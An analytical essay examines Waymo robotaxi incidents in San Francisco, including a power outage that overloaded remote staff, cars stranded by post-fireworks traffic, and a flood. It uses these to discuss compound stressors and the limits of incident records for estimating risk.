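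Dark traffic lights alone did not stop most cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Dividing the 1,593 stops by that number would not give a failure rate, because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. A car that waited three minutes and then crossed could also count in both figures.

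Waymo's main explanation is the backlog of requests. Suppose the remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, waits stay short. If 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two every minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait six minutes. A small outage that keeps requests within the staff's capacity would not reveal this problem. Waymo had used the same procedure successfully in smaller outages, and neither of its accounts describes a test with a fleet-wide surge in requests.

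The backlog probably made itself worse, as retries do in an overloaded network. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stalled cars were blocking others, and that a poorly managed queue can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. The surge also slowed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to get cars moved, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 PM, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

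It is unclear how much the network contributed to the delays. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Two days after the outage, a Waymo spokesperson blamed delayed confirmations partly on its "impact on local connectivity" (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, 2025). The filing, made more than five weeks later, attributes the delays to the volume of requests and does not mention the network. Waymo's logs could settle whether the network or overloaded staff caused the delays, by showing whether the time passed before staff received the cars' requests or between receipt and answer.

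The stressors were not independent, because one fire knocked out traffic lights, disrupted traffic and phone service, and cut power at Waymo's facilities. It also made each stalled car a bigger problem, because emergency crews were busier than usual. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with a daily average of 507. Multiplying the separate probabilities of these conditions would have made the combination look almost impossible.

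Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can cross intersections without asking remote staff. This should reduce the staff's workload, but the message has to reach the cars before the phone network fails. Marking a region this way also removes a human check when streets are unusually disorderly. A test of the new procedure should therefore include lost messages and erratic drivers.

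Regulators have dealt with parts of the problem. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, operators must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The DMV also requires operators that receive an emergency message to direct their cars out of the area within two minutes. The DMV explains in its statement of reasons that the duty to obey such messages comes from a 2024 law, not from the outage. San Francisco asked the other regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to take up disaster planning early, but the commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) has no section on it.

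### Flat batteries and flooded streets in 2026

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge after fireworks there. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* in The Machine Record, an incident registry. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the idling cars blocked traffic for hours. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also describes a separate hazard, in which one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

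The stranding combined congestion with an energy limit. Suppose a car has 8 kilowatt-hours left and needs 2 to drive to its depot, while its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 2 kilowatts. On a normal half-hour trip it uses 3 kilowatt-hours. If the trip takes four hours, it needs 10 and runs out of charge on the way. Neither the jam nor the low charge would strand the car on its own, so this would be an emergent failure. A reserve calculated only from distance would not cover the energy the car uses while stuck in traffic.

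The fireworks crowd caused the traffic jam that drained the cars' batteries. Once some cars had stopped, they made the jam worse for the rest. Waymo blamed congestion, but that does not explain why some cars had too little charge to wait it out. The changes made after the December outage would not have helped, because they address dark traffic lights.

Heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, and Waymo paused its service there at about 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car blocked a flooded intersection, and floodwater or some other fault disabled another elsewhere in the city. Waymo said that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can stall and request help at once, though it does not help any of them cope with water. Flooding alone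 could explain both stalled cars, so this incident is weak evidence of a compound failure.

### What incident records can and cannot show

These incidents show that stressors coincide in practice and can share a cause, but not how often this happens, since all three involve one company in one city. The number of stressors also depends on how they are counted. An analyst could count one in the December failure, the power cut, or at least four: dark traffic lights, disorderly traffic, overloaded staff and a weak network. Comparing such counts with those for conventional software would therefore mean little.

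Incident records also rarely show how the system would have coped with each stressor alone. The December outage comes closest, because the traffic lights were out for hours before requests surged, and Waymo reports few problems in that period. But the firefighters found a car in their way at 2:20 PM, and a resident reported another at an intersection without working lights minutes later. The sun also set just before 5 PM, so darkness may have contributed to the surge. No part of the day shows how the cars would have handled a surge in requests, or a failing network, with the traffic lights working.

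A larger collection of failures would not solve this without records of ordinary days. Suppose half of all recorded failures involved the same two stressors. If both stressors are present on half of all days, failures are no more likely on those days than on others. If both are present on only one day in 100, failures are 99 times as likely on those days as on others. Calculating the risk therefore requires the share of all days with both stressors, which failure records can't provide because nobody files a report when a car runs without failing.

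Companies also control much of the evidence. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Waymo declined to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the total three weeks later, but SFMTA still couldn't see where each stop happened or how long it lasted. The city's own records contain 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but they undercount the problem because staff put emergency work before paperwork. Waymo's 1,593 stops include many that probably bothered nobody.

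Even without hindsight, a tester could have built a reasonable compound scenario before December from specific earlier warnings. Smith and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that covered lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and cars blocking the road. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline over 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

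The accounts of these three incidents don't mention any adversarial perturbation of a model's input, so they provide no field evidence on attacks combined with other stressors. They don't rule out such attacks either, because a car that misreads an altered sign during a storm may look like one that misreads a wet sign. To tell the two apart, the operator would have to keep the original sensor data and check it for tampering.
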